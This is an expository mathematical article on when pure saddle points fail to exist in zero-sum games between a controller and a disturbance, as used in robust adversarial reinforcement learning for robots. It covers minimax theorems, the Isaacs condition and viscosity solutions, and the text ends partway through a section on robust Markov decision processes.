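# When pure saddle points fail to exist in games between a controller and a disturbance

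## Control games, guarantees and saddle points

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors. Engineers design or train it on a model, which is never quite right. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, the load may be heavier, or somebody may bump into the robot. Robust control is the study of controllers that keep working despite such errors. A standard approach is to treat everything the model leaves out as the work of an opponent who picks the most harmful disturbance available. This makes the control problem a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side loses, the other gains.

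Robotics researchers now train controllers by playing that game in simulation. The controller, or protagonist, learns against a second agent, the disturbance, which acts on the same system and learns to make it fail. Descriptions of the method usually give its goal as a saddle point, a pair of policies where neither side gains by changing its policy alone. With deterministic policies, such a pair can fail to exist even in a game with a one-line cost function.

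### A robot and the force that pushes it

In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to walk while a second neural network pushed it. They argued that random pushes, the usual practice, can be too violent early in training and too weak later, whereas a force that depends on the robot's current state can stay near the limit of what the robot can withstand. Two real Unitree robots running the trained controller walked over slopes, stairs and greasy surfaces.

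The state x of this game holds the positions and speeds of the robot's body and joints. At each control step, the protagonist chooses an action u, the motor commands, and the disturbance chooses an action v, a force with three components. The dynamics then give the next state, f(x, u, v). The cost of a step measures how far the robot strays from the commanded motion and from the right orientation and body height, and J is the total cost over the run.

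A pure policy assigns one action to each state. A mixed policy randomly selects either individual actions or a whole policy. If the dynamics are deterministic, a pure policy for each player and a starting state determine the entire run and its cost. J(u, v) denotes this cost, where u and v are policies, or single actions in a one-step game.

In the plain zero-sum version, the controller minimises J and the disturbance maximises it. Long and colleagues change this slightly by also rewarding the controller for smooth motion and penalising the disturbance for the force it uses.

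### From H-infinity control to adversarial training

The idea of treating the disturbance as an opponent comes from H-infinity control, which limits how much a disturbance can affect the error. The designer picks a bound γ and looks for a controller that keeps the size of the error below γ times the size of the disturbance, for every possible disturbance. Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* applied this to reinforcement learning, where an agent improves a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. The paper treats modelling error as an extra input w, since both make the real state drift away from the predicted one. If z is the error, the H-infinity requirement is that the integral of |z|² − γ²|w|² over time never becomes positive. The best controller by this measure solves a game, choosing the control input u to minimise the maximum of the integral over w.

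Morimoto and Doya trained an actor to control the system, a disturber to perturb it and a critic to estimate the value of states. On a linearised pendulum, the learned policies came close to the analytic H-infinity solution. On the full swing-up task, they trained robust and standard controllers with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested them with 3 kg and 0.3. Only the robust controller swung the pendulum up in the test.

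*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended the scheme to deep neural networks and gave it its current name. One of its test systems is a simulated two-legged walker with seven links, six motorised joints and a 17-dimensional state. The disturbance applies a two-dimensional force to each foot. Training alternates between improving the protagonist for a number of updates while the disturbance is frozen and improving the disturbance while the protagonist is frozen. This cycle repeats "until convergence", which for the walker meant 500 rounds. With no disturbance present, the best walker trained this way scored 5854, compared with 5418 for the best one trained alone. For the simulated swimmer and hopper, the best ones trained alone scored slightly higher.

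Holding one side's policy fixed makes ordinary learning algorithms usable, because the other side then faces a standard single-agent control problem. An optimal solution to that problem is a best response, a policy that is optimal against a fixed opponent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this equivalence is exact while the opponent's policy stays fixed and fails as soon as both sides learn at once. The method of alternating updates has changed little since 2017. *UACER* (2025) uses the same alternation and updates the disturbance first.

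### What each side can guarantee

Suppose the protagonist has to settle on u first, and the disturbance then picks the worst reply. The lowest cost the protagonist can guarantee is the upper value,

V⁺ = inf_u sup_v J(u, v).

With the order reversed, the highest cost the disturbance can guarantee is the lower value,

V⁻ = sup_v inf_u J(u, v).

Here inf is the greatest lower bound and sup the least upper bound. They are the same as min and max whenever some choice actually reaches the bound. The gap is V⁺ − V⁻. (Much of the learning literature counts rewards, which the protagonist maximises, so the protagonist's guarantee appears there as a max-min.)

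The gap is never negative. For any particular choices u₀ and v₀,

inf_u J(u, v₀) ≤ J(u₀, v₀) ≤ sup_v J(u₀, v).

The left end does not depend on u₀ and the right end does not depend on v₀, so taking the sup of the left over v₀ and the inf of the right over u₀ gives V⁻ ≤ V⁺. This is weak duality, and it holds for any J.

The two ends of the same line differ by what the disturbance could gain by switching to a best response plus what the protagonist could gain by switching to its own. This sum is called the exploitability of the pair, and it is at least V⁺ − V⁻. So when the gap is 1, any pair of policies that a training run produces has an exploitability of at least 1 unit of cost.

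A saddle point is a pair (u₀, v₀) with

J(u₀, v) ≤ J(u₀, v₀) ≤ J(u, v₀) for all u and v.

*Saddle points* (LaValle, 2020) describes a saddle point as a pair of choices that neither player regrets afterwards. A game may have several saddle points, but they all have the same value. The players can therefore aim for different ones without either doing worse.

A saddle point exists if and only if the gap is zero and both outer optima are attained, meaning that some u₀ achieves V⁺ and some v₀ achieves V⁻. If (u₀, v₀) is a saddle point, then V⁺ ≤ sup_v J(u₀, v) = J(u₀, v₀) = inf_u J(u, v₀) ≤ V⁻, and by weak duality, equality holds throughout. Conversely, suppose the gap is zero, and let u₀ and v₀ attain the common value V. Then V = inf_u J(u, v₀) ≤ J(u₀, v₀) ≤ sup_v J(u₀, v) = V, so J(u₀, v₀) equals V and both saddle inequalities follow.

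The upper and lower values can be equal even when no saddle point exists. Suppose the controller chooses a stiffness k ≥ 0, the disturbance chooses a push v between −1 and 1, and the cost is v²/(1 + k). Both values are 0, but no finite k guarantees a cost of 0, so there is no saddle point. This hardly matters in practice, since k = 999 guarantees a cost of at most 0.001. In general, when the gap between the values is zero, there is for any positive tolerance a pair of choices from which neither side can gain more than that tolerance by changing its own choice. When the gap is positive, this fails for small enough tolerances.

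### A cost of (u + v)²

In a one-step game, the controller applies a force u and the disturbance applies a force v, both between −1 and 1. The cost is the square of the net force, (u + v)².

If the protagonist commits to u, the disturbance's worst reply is a full push in the same direction, which makes the cost (1 + |u|)². This is smallest at u = 0, so V⁺ = 1. If the disturbance commits to v, the protagonist chooses u = −v and the cost is 0, so V⁻ = 0. Because V⁺ exceeds V⁻ by 1, no pure saddle point exists.

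One can also see this without the theorem. When the net force is not zero, the protagonist does better by cancelling it. When the net force is zero, the disturbance does better by moving to one of the ends. Some player always wants to move, and two players who keep acting on that wish go round in a circle. Three actions for each side are enough to show the pattern:

| Cost | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 |
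|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| u = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u = 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

In such a table, a saddle point is an entry that is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column. The row maxima are 4, 1 and 4, and every column minimum is 0, so no entry is both.

The upper value belongs in an engineer's specification. With u = 0, the cost never exceeds 1 for any push, and every other fixed action has a higher maximum cost. The lower value is zero, because a controller that knew each push in advance could cancel it. The gap between the two values is therefore how much knowing the push in advance lowers the guaranteed cost.

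Confusing the two numbers can produce a controller that does badly when the disturbance changes. A controller fully trained against a fixed disturbance of v = 1 settles on u = −1 and scores 0. If the disturbance then changes to v = −1, the score rises to 4, which is four times the worst score of a controller that does nothing.

H-infinity control relies only on the upper value. It guarantees that the controller limits the worst case, and this holds even without a saddle point, which would also require the disturbance to have a pure policy that prevents any controller from doing better than the upper value.

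### What the minimax theorems require

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two values agree. John von Neumann proved the first in 1928, for finite tables of costs in which each side chooses a probability distribution over its actions. The expected cost is then linear in each distribution separately, and the sets of distributions are simplexes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the triangle. These conditions guarantee a saddle point. Simons, in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, dates von Neumann's extension to more general costs on compact convex sets to 1937. Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, credit the 1928 paper with already covering more general costs, but only on simplexes.

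Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, gave the form that fits control best, because it can apply to definite actions as well as to probabilities. In terms of costs, it has these premises:

- The choice sets of both players are convex (they contain every average of two of their members), and at least one is compact, which for a set of forces means bounded with its end points included.
- J is quasi-convex in u: for each v and each level c, the choices u that keep the cost at or below c form a convex set.
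- J is quasi-concave in v: for each u and each c, the choices v that push the cost to c or above form a convex set.
- J is lower semicontinuous in u and upper semicontinuous in v, so that the two sets just described are also closed. Continuity is more than enough.

Then inf_u sup_v J = sup_v inf_u J. If both sets are compact, both outer optima are attained and a saddle point exists.

The game with cost (u + v)² meets all of these conditions except quasi-concavity in v. The interval from −1 to 1 is convex and compact, the cost is continuous, and for each v it is convex in u. But at u = 0, the cost is at least 1 only when the disturbance pushes fully left (v = −1) or fully right (v = 1). These two points do not form a convex set, because their average, v = 0, is no push and gives a cost of 0.

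Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The cost u² + v² is as convex in v as the earlier cost, yet it has saddle points at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both with value 1. The two costs differ only by the term 2uv, so that term causes the whole gap. In continuous time, the corresponding comparison uses the Hamiltonian, which is the running cost plus the value gradient times the rate of change of the state.

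The continuity premise matters too. In Sion's counterexample, put in terms of costs, the controller chooses u and the disturbance chooses v, each from 0 to 1. The cost is 0 if u = 0 and v is below ½, or if u = 1 and v is ½ or more; otherwise it is 1. The convexity conditions all hold, but the cost jumps at v = ½, and the upper value is 1 while the lower value is 0. Such jumps are easy to find in robotics, where a slightly harder push can make a robot fall and incur a fixed penalty instead of recovering.

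For a walking robot, the premises must hold for J as a function of whole policies. If the sets of allowed forces are convex, an average of policies is also a policy, so the premise that the policy sets are convex is easy to meet. There is little reason to expect the other premises to hold. A disturbance policy that topples the robot to the left and one that topples it to the right may average to a policy that leaves it standing, which would be the same failure of quasi-concavity on a larger scale.

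The literature on adversarial training mostly assumes that the min-max and the max-min are equal. Pinto and colleagues state this equality for stochastic policies, citing earlier work on zero-sum games. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) makes the interchange of min and max a condition on the solution. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, state the equality but then train with a non-zero-sum game, arguing that a zero-sum attacker does not reliably keep improving.

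*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) is more careful and limits the guarantee of an equilibrium to finite state and action spaces. Forces on a robot vary continuously, so it does not meet this condition. Even where the condition holds, it guarantees an equilibrium only in mixed policies. Garrido-Merchán works through a finite game with two states in which the optimal policies randomise in both states. The three-by-three game in the table above is also finite and has no pure saddle point.

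## The Isaacs condition

Checking the premises of a minimax theorem on whole policies is hard for a system as complicated as a walking robot. Continuous time allows a much simpler test, which looks at a single instant and uses the value function to score each direction of motion. It then compares the result when the controller chooses first with the result when the disturbance does. If the order makes no difference at any instant, the whole game has no gap.

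The Isaacs condition is named after Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit problems in the early 1950s. *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) traces the theory of differential games, in which the state follows a differential equation, to that work. The work attracted little attention until Isaacs published a book in 1965.

### The game in continuous time

From time 0 to a final time T, the state follows

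dx/dt = f(t, x, u, v),

so f now gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. The cost is

J = g(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(t, x, u, v) dt,

where ℓ is the running cost and g is a final cost that depends on where the run ends.

A pure policy still gives one action for each time and state, but Bernhard notes that many examples need discontinuous policies, for which the differential equation may have no solution or several. Krasovskii and Subbotin avoided this problem by having the protagonist read the state at a series of times and hold each action until the next reading. The policy's guarantee is the highest cost that any disturbance can cause, in the limit as the time between readings shrinks to zero. Plaksin and Kalev (2024) brought this definition into adversarial training in *Zero-Sum Positional Differential Games as a Framework for Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

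The disturbance in this definition can be any function of time. Letting it react to the state would not make it more harmful. *Convexity and Hamiltonian equations in differential games* (Goebel, 1998) explains that once one side has fixed its policy, the other can do equally well by setting the same actions in advance as a function of time.

When neither side has fixed a policy, feedback matters a great deal. In Goebel's example, dx/dt = u + v, both actions lie between −1 and 1, x starts at 0, and the cost is |x(1)|. If both sides must choose all their actions in advance, only the average of each side's actions over time matters. The upper value is then 1 and the lower value is 0, as in the earlier one-step game with cost (u + v)².

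Suppose the protagonist reads the state every h seconds and pushes fully left when x is positive and fully right when it is negative. The state then stays within 2h of zero, whatever the disturbance does. As h shrinks, the guaranteed cost falls to 0 and the gap disappears.

### From a short interval to two equations

Let V⁺(t, x) be the upper value of the game that starts in state x at time t. Over a short interval h, the protagonist commits to u, and the disturbance then picks v. Dynamic programming splits the cost into what the players incur during the interval and the value of the game that remains:

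V⁺(t, x) = min_u max_v [h ℓ(t, x, u, v) + V⁺(t + h, x + h f(t, x, u, v))],

up to errors much smaller than h. If V⁺ is differentiable, its first-order expansion is

V⁺(t + h, x + h f) ≈ V⁺(t, x) + h ∂V⁺/∂t + h ∇V⁺ · f.

The first two terms on the right contain neither u nor v, so they come out of the min and the max. Subtracting V⁺(t, x) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h go to zero leaves

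∂V⁺/∂t + min_u max_v [ℓ + ∇V⁺ · f] = 0, with V⁺(T, x) = g(x).

The expression in brackets is the Hamiltonian,

H(t, x, p, u, v) = ℓ(t, x, u, v) + p · f(t, x, u, v),

evaluated at p = ∇V⁺. Each component of p is the later cost of moving the state one unit in that direction. The Hamiltonian therefore adds the cost that the players incur now to the rate at which their actions change the cost still to come.

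If the disturbance commits first in each interval, the same steps give

∂V⁻/∂t + max_v min_u H(t, x, ∇V⁻, u, v) = 0, with V⁻(T, x) = g(x).

These are the upper and lower Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations, or Isaacs equations for short. H⁺(t, x, p) denotes the min-max of the Hamiltonian, and H⁻(t, x, p) denotes the max-min. Weak duality gives H⁻ ≤ H⁺.

The small errors can be dropped even though they add up over many intervals. Plaksin and Kalev show that if the value function is continuously differentiable, then for any ε > 0 the error per interval is at most εh once h is small enough. A run has about T/h intervals, so the total error is at most about εT.

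Kaise (2005), in *Inf-sup type differential games and Isaacs equations*, derives the equations in the same way and points out that the notation can be misleading. Many papers define values through strategies that react to the opponent's current action, and in those definitions inf and sup appear in the opposite order from the corresponding equation.

### The condition and the theorem

The Isaacs condition is

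min_u max_v H(t, x, p, u, v) = max_v min_u H(t, x, p, u, v) for every t, x and p.

The vector p ranges over all possible gradients because the value function's gradient is unknown until the game is solved. For fixed t, x and p, the condition concerns a one-step game in u and v alone. If the action sets are compact and H is continuous, the condition holds exactly when each of these games has a saddle point, so Krasovskii and Subbotin called it the saddle point condition in a small game.

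The value theorem states that under the Isaacs condition, V⁺(t, x) = V⁻(t, x) for every starting time and state. Plaksin and Kalev, who take the theorem from a 1995 book by Subbotin, list these assumptions:

- Both action sets are compact.
- f, ℓ and g are continuous.
- |f| + |ℓ| is at most c(1 + |x|) for some constant c, which keeps the state from running off to infinity before time T.
- On any bounded region, f and ℓ are Lipschitz in x, meaning that a small change in the state changes them by at most a fixed multiple of its size. Each pair of action histories then produces exactly one run.

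Under the Isaacs condition, the upper and lower equations are identical and have the same final cost. If both values solve this equation and it has only one solution, the values are equal. Most of the proof consists of establishing those two premises, which Evans and Souganidis did in 1984, according to Kaise. Kaise's own version also assumes that f, ℓ and g are bounded and uniformly continuous and that g is Lipschitz.

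Before then, several groups had proved that a value exists under different definitions of a policy, but it was unclear whether these values were the same. Bernhard reports that the uniqueness result also showed that they all coincide.

Plaksin and Kalev conclude from the theorem that when the Isaacs condition holds, neither side can improve its guarantee by learning the history of the state or the opponent's current action. Knowing the push in advance therefore does not help the protagonist in Goebel's game, unlike in the one-step game.

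Even when the upper and lower values are equal, an exactly optimal pair of policies may not exist, but near-optimal pure policies are enough in practice. Plaksin and Kalev show how to find them when V is continuously differentiable. At each reading, the protagonist picks the action that minimises the worst-case Hamiltonian. If the intervals between readings are short enough, this guarantees a cost within εT of V.

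The continuity assumptions matter for legged robots. When a rigid foot hits rigid ground, its velocity jumps, which no continuous f can describe. The theorem does cover a model in which the ground gives way slightly, as long as the contact forces vary smoothly enough with the state.

### What a viscosity solution is for

The derivation assumed that the value function has a gradient, but often it does not. In *Differential Games, Optimal Control and Directional Derivatives of Viscosity Solutions*, Lions and Souganidis (1984) observe that value functions are usually not smooth enough for the Isaacs equations to make sense in any obvious way. Xiao and Başar (2003) make the same point about nonlinear H-infinity control.

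A small change to Goebel's example shows the difficulty. Let the protagonist push up to twice as hard as the disturbance, so that u lies between −2 and 2. The minimum of pu is −2|p| and the maximum of pv is |p|, so the Isaacs equation becomes

∂V/∂t − |∂V/∂x| = 0, with V(1, x) = |x|.

The function W(t, x) = |x| − (1 − t) has the right final value and satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0, where it has a kink. But W(0, 0) = −1, and the cost |x(1)| cannot be negative, so ignoring kinks lets in false solutions. The true value is the larger of |x| − (1 − t) and 0, because the protagonist can bring the state towards zero at a net speed of 1 and then hold it there. The true value also has kinks, at |x| = 1 − t, so forbidding kinks would rule it out.

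Viscosity solutions solve this problem. Bardi (2016), in *PDEs for differential games*, credits the idea to a 1983 paper by Crandall and Lions. It replaces the missing gradient of V with the gradients of smooth functions φ that touch V at the point in question. Under the Isaacs condition, with H⁺ = H⁻, a continuous V with the right final value is a viscosity solution if:

- whenever φ touches V from below at (t, x), ∂φ/∂t + H⁺(t, x, ∇φ) ≤ 0;
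- whenever φ touches V from above at (t, x), ∂φ/∂t + H⁺(t, x, ∇φ) ≥ 0.

Where V is differentiable, φ must have the same derivatives as V, and the two inequalities together give the original equation. At a kink, the inequalities still follow from dynamic programming, which says that the min-max equals V(t, x) to first order. If φ lies below V and equals it at (t, x), replacing V with φ in the later cost can only lower the min-max, so the new value is at most φ(t, x) to first order. Expanding φ then gives the first inequality.

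The false solution W fails this test. The function φ(t, x) = t − 1 touches W from below along x = 0. Since φ has time derivative 1 and slope 0 in x, the left side of the first inequality is 1, but it must be at most 0. The true value passes the test at all its kinks.

### Two ways to satisfy the condition

The easier way is separability. Suppose that

f = f₁(t, x, u) + f₂(t, x, v) and ℓ = ℓ₁(t, x, u) + ℓ₂(t, x, v).

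Then for any p, the Hamiltonian is a term in u plus a term in v. The protagonist minimises the first term and the disturbance maximises the second. Neither choice depends on the other, so the order of minimisation and maximisation makes no difference, even if the functions are highly nonlinear or the action sets contain only a few points.

External forces on a mechanical system fit this pattern. If q holds the positions of the joints, the equations of motion are

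M(q) d²q/dt² = B u + E(q) v − c(q, dq/dt),

where M is the mass matrix, B and E turn motor commands and outside pushes into joint forces, and c collects gravity and velocity effects. Dividing by M leaves the acceleration as a term in u plus a term in v. Two of Plaksin and Kalev's test systems have this form, a pendulum with a disturbance at the tip of its rod and a simulated swimmer with one on its tail. Pursuit games usually have it too, as Bernhard notes, since the pursuer's action moves only the pursuer and the evader's moves only the evader.

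Plaksin and Kalev describe the condition as general enough for real-world systems and easy to check. This is mostly fair for the dynamics of a pushed robot, but the running cost needs its own check. A penalty on motor effort contains only u, and the penalty that Long and colleagues put on the disturbance's force contains only v, so their sum separates into a term in u and a term in v. A penalty on squared acceleration, which an engineer might add to discourage jerky motion, does not separate. For a unit mass with speed x and dx/dt = u + v, that penalty is (u + v)², which includes the same product 2uv that caused the gap in the one-step game.

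Separability also fails when the protagonist's action changes how strongly the disturbance acts. Kaise considers the dynamics F(t, x, u) + σ(t, x, u)v, with a penalty of |v|²/2 on the disturbance v. The Isaacs condition holds if σ does not depend on u, but can fail if it does.

The second way allows some products between the actions. If both action sets are convex and compact, and H is continuous, convex in u and concave in v, then the min-max and the max-min are equal by Sion's theorem. However, if H = ℓ + p · f is convex in u for every p, then f must be affine in u, meaning a constant plus a linear term. Replacing p by kp, with k > 0, and dividing by k shows that ℓ/k + p · f is convex in u, and so is its limit p · f as k grows. The same argument with −p shows that −p · f is also convex in u, so p · f is affine in u for every p, and therefore f is too.

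So f must be affine in u for each fixed v and, by the same argument, affine in v for each fixed u. Setting p = 0 shows that ℓ must be convex in u and concave in v. Goebel applies this sign change to the state instead of the gradient to show that, in games with a convex-concave cost, the state can enter the running cost only through a linear term that neither action multiplies.

This requirement is less restrictive than it looks, because motor torques and outside forces usually enter the dynamics affinely. It also allows terms such as uv, which are linear in each action separately.

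### Products and cosines

Let dx/dt = uv, with x(0) = 0 and J = x(1). The disturbance v scales the controller's command u and reverses it when v is negative. The Hamiltonian is puv, which is not separable.

If both actions range over the interval from −1 to 1, the condition holds. If the protagonist commits to u first, the disturbance can raise puv to |p||u|, so the protagonist chooses u = 0 to keep this maximum at 0. If the disturbance commits to v first, the protagonist can lower puv to −|p||v|, so the disturbance chooses v = 0 to keep this minimum at 0. Therefore H⁺ = H⁻ = 0, and the value of the game is 0.

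If each side can choose only −1 or 1, the condition fails at every nonzero p. Whoever chooses second sets the sign of the product, so H⁺ = |p| and H⁻ = −|p|. The game's upper value is 1 and its lower value is −1.

This matters for learning algorithms that replace a range of forces with a finite grid. Plaksin and Kalev show that their results still hold after the replacement if the grid leaves both H⁺ and H⁻ unchanged. In their pendulum game, each player has ten evenly spaced actions, none of them zero, but H⁺ and H⁻ remain equal because the game is separable. In the product game, ten evenly spaced actions from −1 to 1 would have a smallest magnitude of 1/9, giving H⁺ = |p|/9 and H⁻ = −|p|/9. Eleven evenly spaced actions would include zero and restore the equality.

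Convex action sets are not enough in general. Plaksin and Kalev give the example

dx/dt = cos(u + v), x(0) = 0, J = x(1),

where both actions range from −π to π and the game lasts one unit of time. If the protagonist commits to u, the disturbance chooses v = −u and the cosine is 1. If the disturbance commits to v, the protagonist chooses u so that u + v is π or −π, and the cosine is −1. For general p, H⁺ = |p| and H⁻ = −|p|.

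Solving the two Isaacs equations gives V⁺(t, x) = x + (1 − t) and V⁻(t, x) = x − (1 − t), so from the starting state the upper value is 1 and the lower value is −1. Plaksin and Kalev find the same gap by working backwards through the discrete-time game. The gap does not depend on the length of the control step, so faster control would not close it. The dynamics are smooth and bounded, and every assumption of the value theorem except the Isaacs condition holds.

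The cosine game is a two-dimensional version of the product game. Since

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v,

the rate of change is the dot product of two unit vectors, (cos u, sin u) and (cos v, −sin v). Each player chooses the direction of one vector but cannot change its length. In one dimension, the only vectors of length 1 are −1 and 1, which gives the version of uv that fails. If both players could also shorten their vectors, all the way to zero, the action sets would be discs, the dot product would be linear in each vector, and the condition would hold. (Randomised actions can have a similar effect, since averaging over directions shortens a vector.)

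### Why the condition is not necessary

The Isaacs condition must hold for every vector p, but a particular game involves only the gradients of its value function, so a failure at any other p does not affect that game.

Take the unit mass again, with dx/dt = u + v, actions between −1 and 1, and running cost (u + v)². Let the final cost be c·x(1), where c is a constant, and let the game last one unit of time. The Hamiltonian is

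H = p(u + v) + (u + v)² = (u + v + p/2)² − p²/4.

For |p| below 2, the protagonist's safest choice is u = −p/2, which gives H⁺ = 1 − p²/4. If the disturbance commits first, its best choice is a full push in the direction of p, which gives H⁻ = 0. H⁺ and H⁻ are both 0 when |p| is 2 or more, but they differ when |p| is below 2, so the Isaacs condition fails for this system whatever the final cost.

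Neither f nor ℓ depends on x, so both value functions are c·x plus a function of time, and their gradient is always c. The gap is then H⁺ − H⁻ at p = c:

| Final cost | Upper value from x = 0 | Lower value from x = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x(1) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3x(1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a final cost of 3x(1), the constant actions u = −1 and v = 1 form a saddle point. The final cost is steep enough that the protagonist does best to push fully left and the disturbance fully right, even when the other pushes fully the opposite way. With no final cost, the players care only about (u + v)², and the gap of the one-step game returns.

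The same reasoning applies to other games. If V⁺ is continuously differentiable and H⁺ = H⁻ at its gradient for every time and state, then V⁺ also solves the lower equation. That equation has only one solution, so V⁻ = V⁺. Conversely, if the two values agree everywhere and are differentiable at some point, both equations hold there, so H⁺ = H⁻ at that gradient. An engineer who has computed a smooth V⁺ can therefore test for a gap without solving the lower equation.

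Rewriting a running cost as a final cost can make the Isaacs condition fail, even though the game is unchanged. *Notes of the course "Differential Equations"* (Bardi, 2023) shows how to do this by adding a state y that accumulates the running cost ℓ, with dy/dt = ℓ. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix, 2011) states the condition for games with only a final cost. Consider the running cost u² + uv − v², with actions between −1 and 1 and no other state or cost. It is convex in u and concave in v, with a saddle point at u = v = 0, so the condition holds. After the conversion, the dynamics are dy/dt = u² + uv − v² and the Hamiltonian is p(u² + uv − v²). At p = −1 the min-max is 1 and the max-min is −1, so the condition fails. The value of the game is still 0, because the value function's gradient with respect to y is always 1, so the failure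 at p = −1 has no effect.

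## Who moves first, and the length of a control step

The Isaacs condition compares two orders of choice at a single instant. On a real machine, the player who chooses second is the one whose action can depend on the opponent's current action. Static friction in a joint effectively chooses second, because it rises to match the torque that the motor applies, while a gust of wind does not depend on the motor's current command.

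### What it is worth to see the opponent's action

As the game with cost (u + v)² showed, the gap is how much the protagonist's guarantee improves if it knows the push in advance. The same holds for any one-step game. A protagonist who sees v before choosing u can follow a rule α, which gives an action α(v) for each v. The best rule picks the cheapest action for each v, so the guaranteed cost is

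min_α max_v J(α(v), v) = max_v min_u J(u, v) = V⁻.

If the disturbance sees u instead, it chooses a rule β(u). By the same argument, it can guarantee V⁺, so the game has a saddle point. In the (u + v)² game, suppose the disturbance pushes fully in the direction of u, and fully right if u = 0. An action u then costs (1 + |u|)², so the protagonist does best with u = 0, at a cost of 1. Against u = 0, no push costs more than 1, so neither side can gain by changing its choice. A one-step game with a continuous cost and compact action sets can therefore lack a pure saddle point only if neither player sees the other's action.

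### Reacting in continuous time

In continuous time, what a player can see is usually defined through a strategy, a rule that responds to the opponent's actions, whereas a policy depends only on the time and the state. Buckdahn and colleagues credit this definition to Varaiya, Roxin, and Elliott and Kalton. A non-anticipative strategy α for the protagonist maps each complete history of pushes v(·) to a complete history of actions u(·). If two histories of pushes agree up to some time r, the protagonist's responses to them must also agree up to time r. The protagonist's action can therefore depend on past and current pushes but not on future ones, so u(t) = −v(t) is a valid strategy.

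Kaise shows that the protagonist's guarantee with such strategies, inf_α sup_v J(α[v], v), is the unique viscosity solution of the lower Isaacs equation. The protagonist in effect chooses second, even though the inf comes first, because α specifies a response to every disturbance v.

Two non-anticipative strategies can contradict each other. Suppose each action is −1 or 1, the protagonist's strategy is u(t) = −v(t), and the disturbance's is v(t) = u(t). Together they require u(t) = −u(t), which is false for both −1 and 1. The pair therefore produces no run and has no cost, so the definition of a saddle point does not apply.

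Buckdahn and colleagues solve this problem with a delay. They divide time into intervals and let a player's actions in each interval depend only on what the opponent did before that interval began. In the first interval, neither player has anything to react to, so both strategies prescribe fixed actions. Those actions determine the responses in the second interval, and so on to the end. Any two non-anticipative strategies with delay therefore produce exactly one run.

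Even an arbitrarily short delay prevents a player from seeing the opponent's current action. Kaise considers the non-anticipative strategies that produce a consistent run against every non-anticipative strategy of the opponent. Delayed strategies belong to this class, by the same interval-by-interval construction. When the protagonist uses strategies from this class, the value it can guarantee solves the upper Isaacs equation. The gap in a continuous-time game is therefore the difference between what a player can guarantee by reacting at once and by reacting slightly later.

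This difference can be large. Let the running cost be (u + v)², with no final cost, actions of −1 or 1, and a duration of one second. A protagonist who reacts at once with u = −v keeps the total cost at zero. If the reaction takes a millisecond instead, the disturbance can predict u in each millisecond from the protagonist's strategy and its own earlier actions, and set v = u. The total cost is then 4, the same as for a protagonist who never reacts.

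Krasovskii and Subbotin used a simpler kind of reaction, the counter-strategy, which gives an action for each time, state and current action of the opponent. Plaksin and Kalev tried a learned version, in which the disturbance's action depends on the time, the state and the controller's action u. The controller then only has to prepare for the min-max order, in which it chooses u first and the disturbance responds.

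### When the information is worthless or late

Under the Isaacs condition, the upper and lower equations are the same, so seeing the opponent's current action does not improve a player's guarantee. In a game that is not separable, it can still help against an opponent who plays badly. The earlier game dx/dt = uv, with J = x(1), x(0) = 0 and actions between −1 and 1, has value 0. If the disturbance holds v = 0.5, a protagonist who sees this can choose u = −1 and get J = −0.5. The disturbance can prevent this by choosing v = 0.

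Information about the state often arrives late because sensors and communication take time. In *Topics in differential games*, Qian shows by example that a game with such a lag need not have a value, so the upper and lower values can differ. Qian also proves that for games of fixed duration that meet the Isaacs condition, both values approach the value of the game without lags as the lags shrink to zero. The same holds for pursuit games under further conditions.

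In the game dx/dt = u + v, with cost |x(1)|, x(0) = 0 and actions between −1 and 1, a protagonist that learns the state δ seconds late can still cancel each of the disturbance's pushes δ seconds after it happens. Only the pushes in the last δ seconds remain, so the final distance from zero is at most δ. No pure policy guarantees less, because the protagonist's actions in those last δ seconds cannot depend on the current pushes. The disturbance can choose between two final positions 2δ apart, and at least one of them is δ or more from zero. The upper value is therefore δ. The lower value is still 0, because a protagonist that knows the disturbance's policy can predict each push and cancel it. The gap between the two values equals the lag. A lag of one second, the whole game, gives the gap of 1 that Goebel found for actions chosen in advance.

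### Robust Markov decision processes

The same question about information arises in discrete time. A Markov decision process has states, actions, and a probability of each next state given the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and a disturbance picks the worst ones from it. The shape of the set determines what the disturbance can react to.

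If the set is state-action rectangular, the disturbance can choose the probabilities separately for each state-action pair. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is the same as seeing the protagonist's action before choosing. If the set is only state-rectangular, the disturbance makes one choice for each state, which has to cover all the actions available there. It therefore commits after seeing the state but before seeing the action.

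Let c(a, p) be the expected cost, now and later, of action a when the disturbance picks p, and let π(a) be the probability that the protagonist takes a. A disturbance that sees the action gives each one its own worst reply, so the expected cost is

Σ π(a) max_p c(a, p).

This is an average of the actions' worst cases, and an average is never below its smallest term. The protagonist can therefore do no better than to take the action with the smallest worst case every time, which is a pure policy. A disturbance that sees only the state has to use the same p for all actions, and the expected cost is

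max_p Σ π(a) c(a, p).

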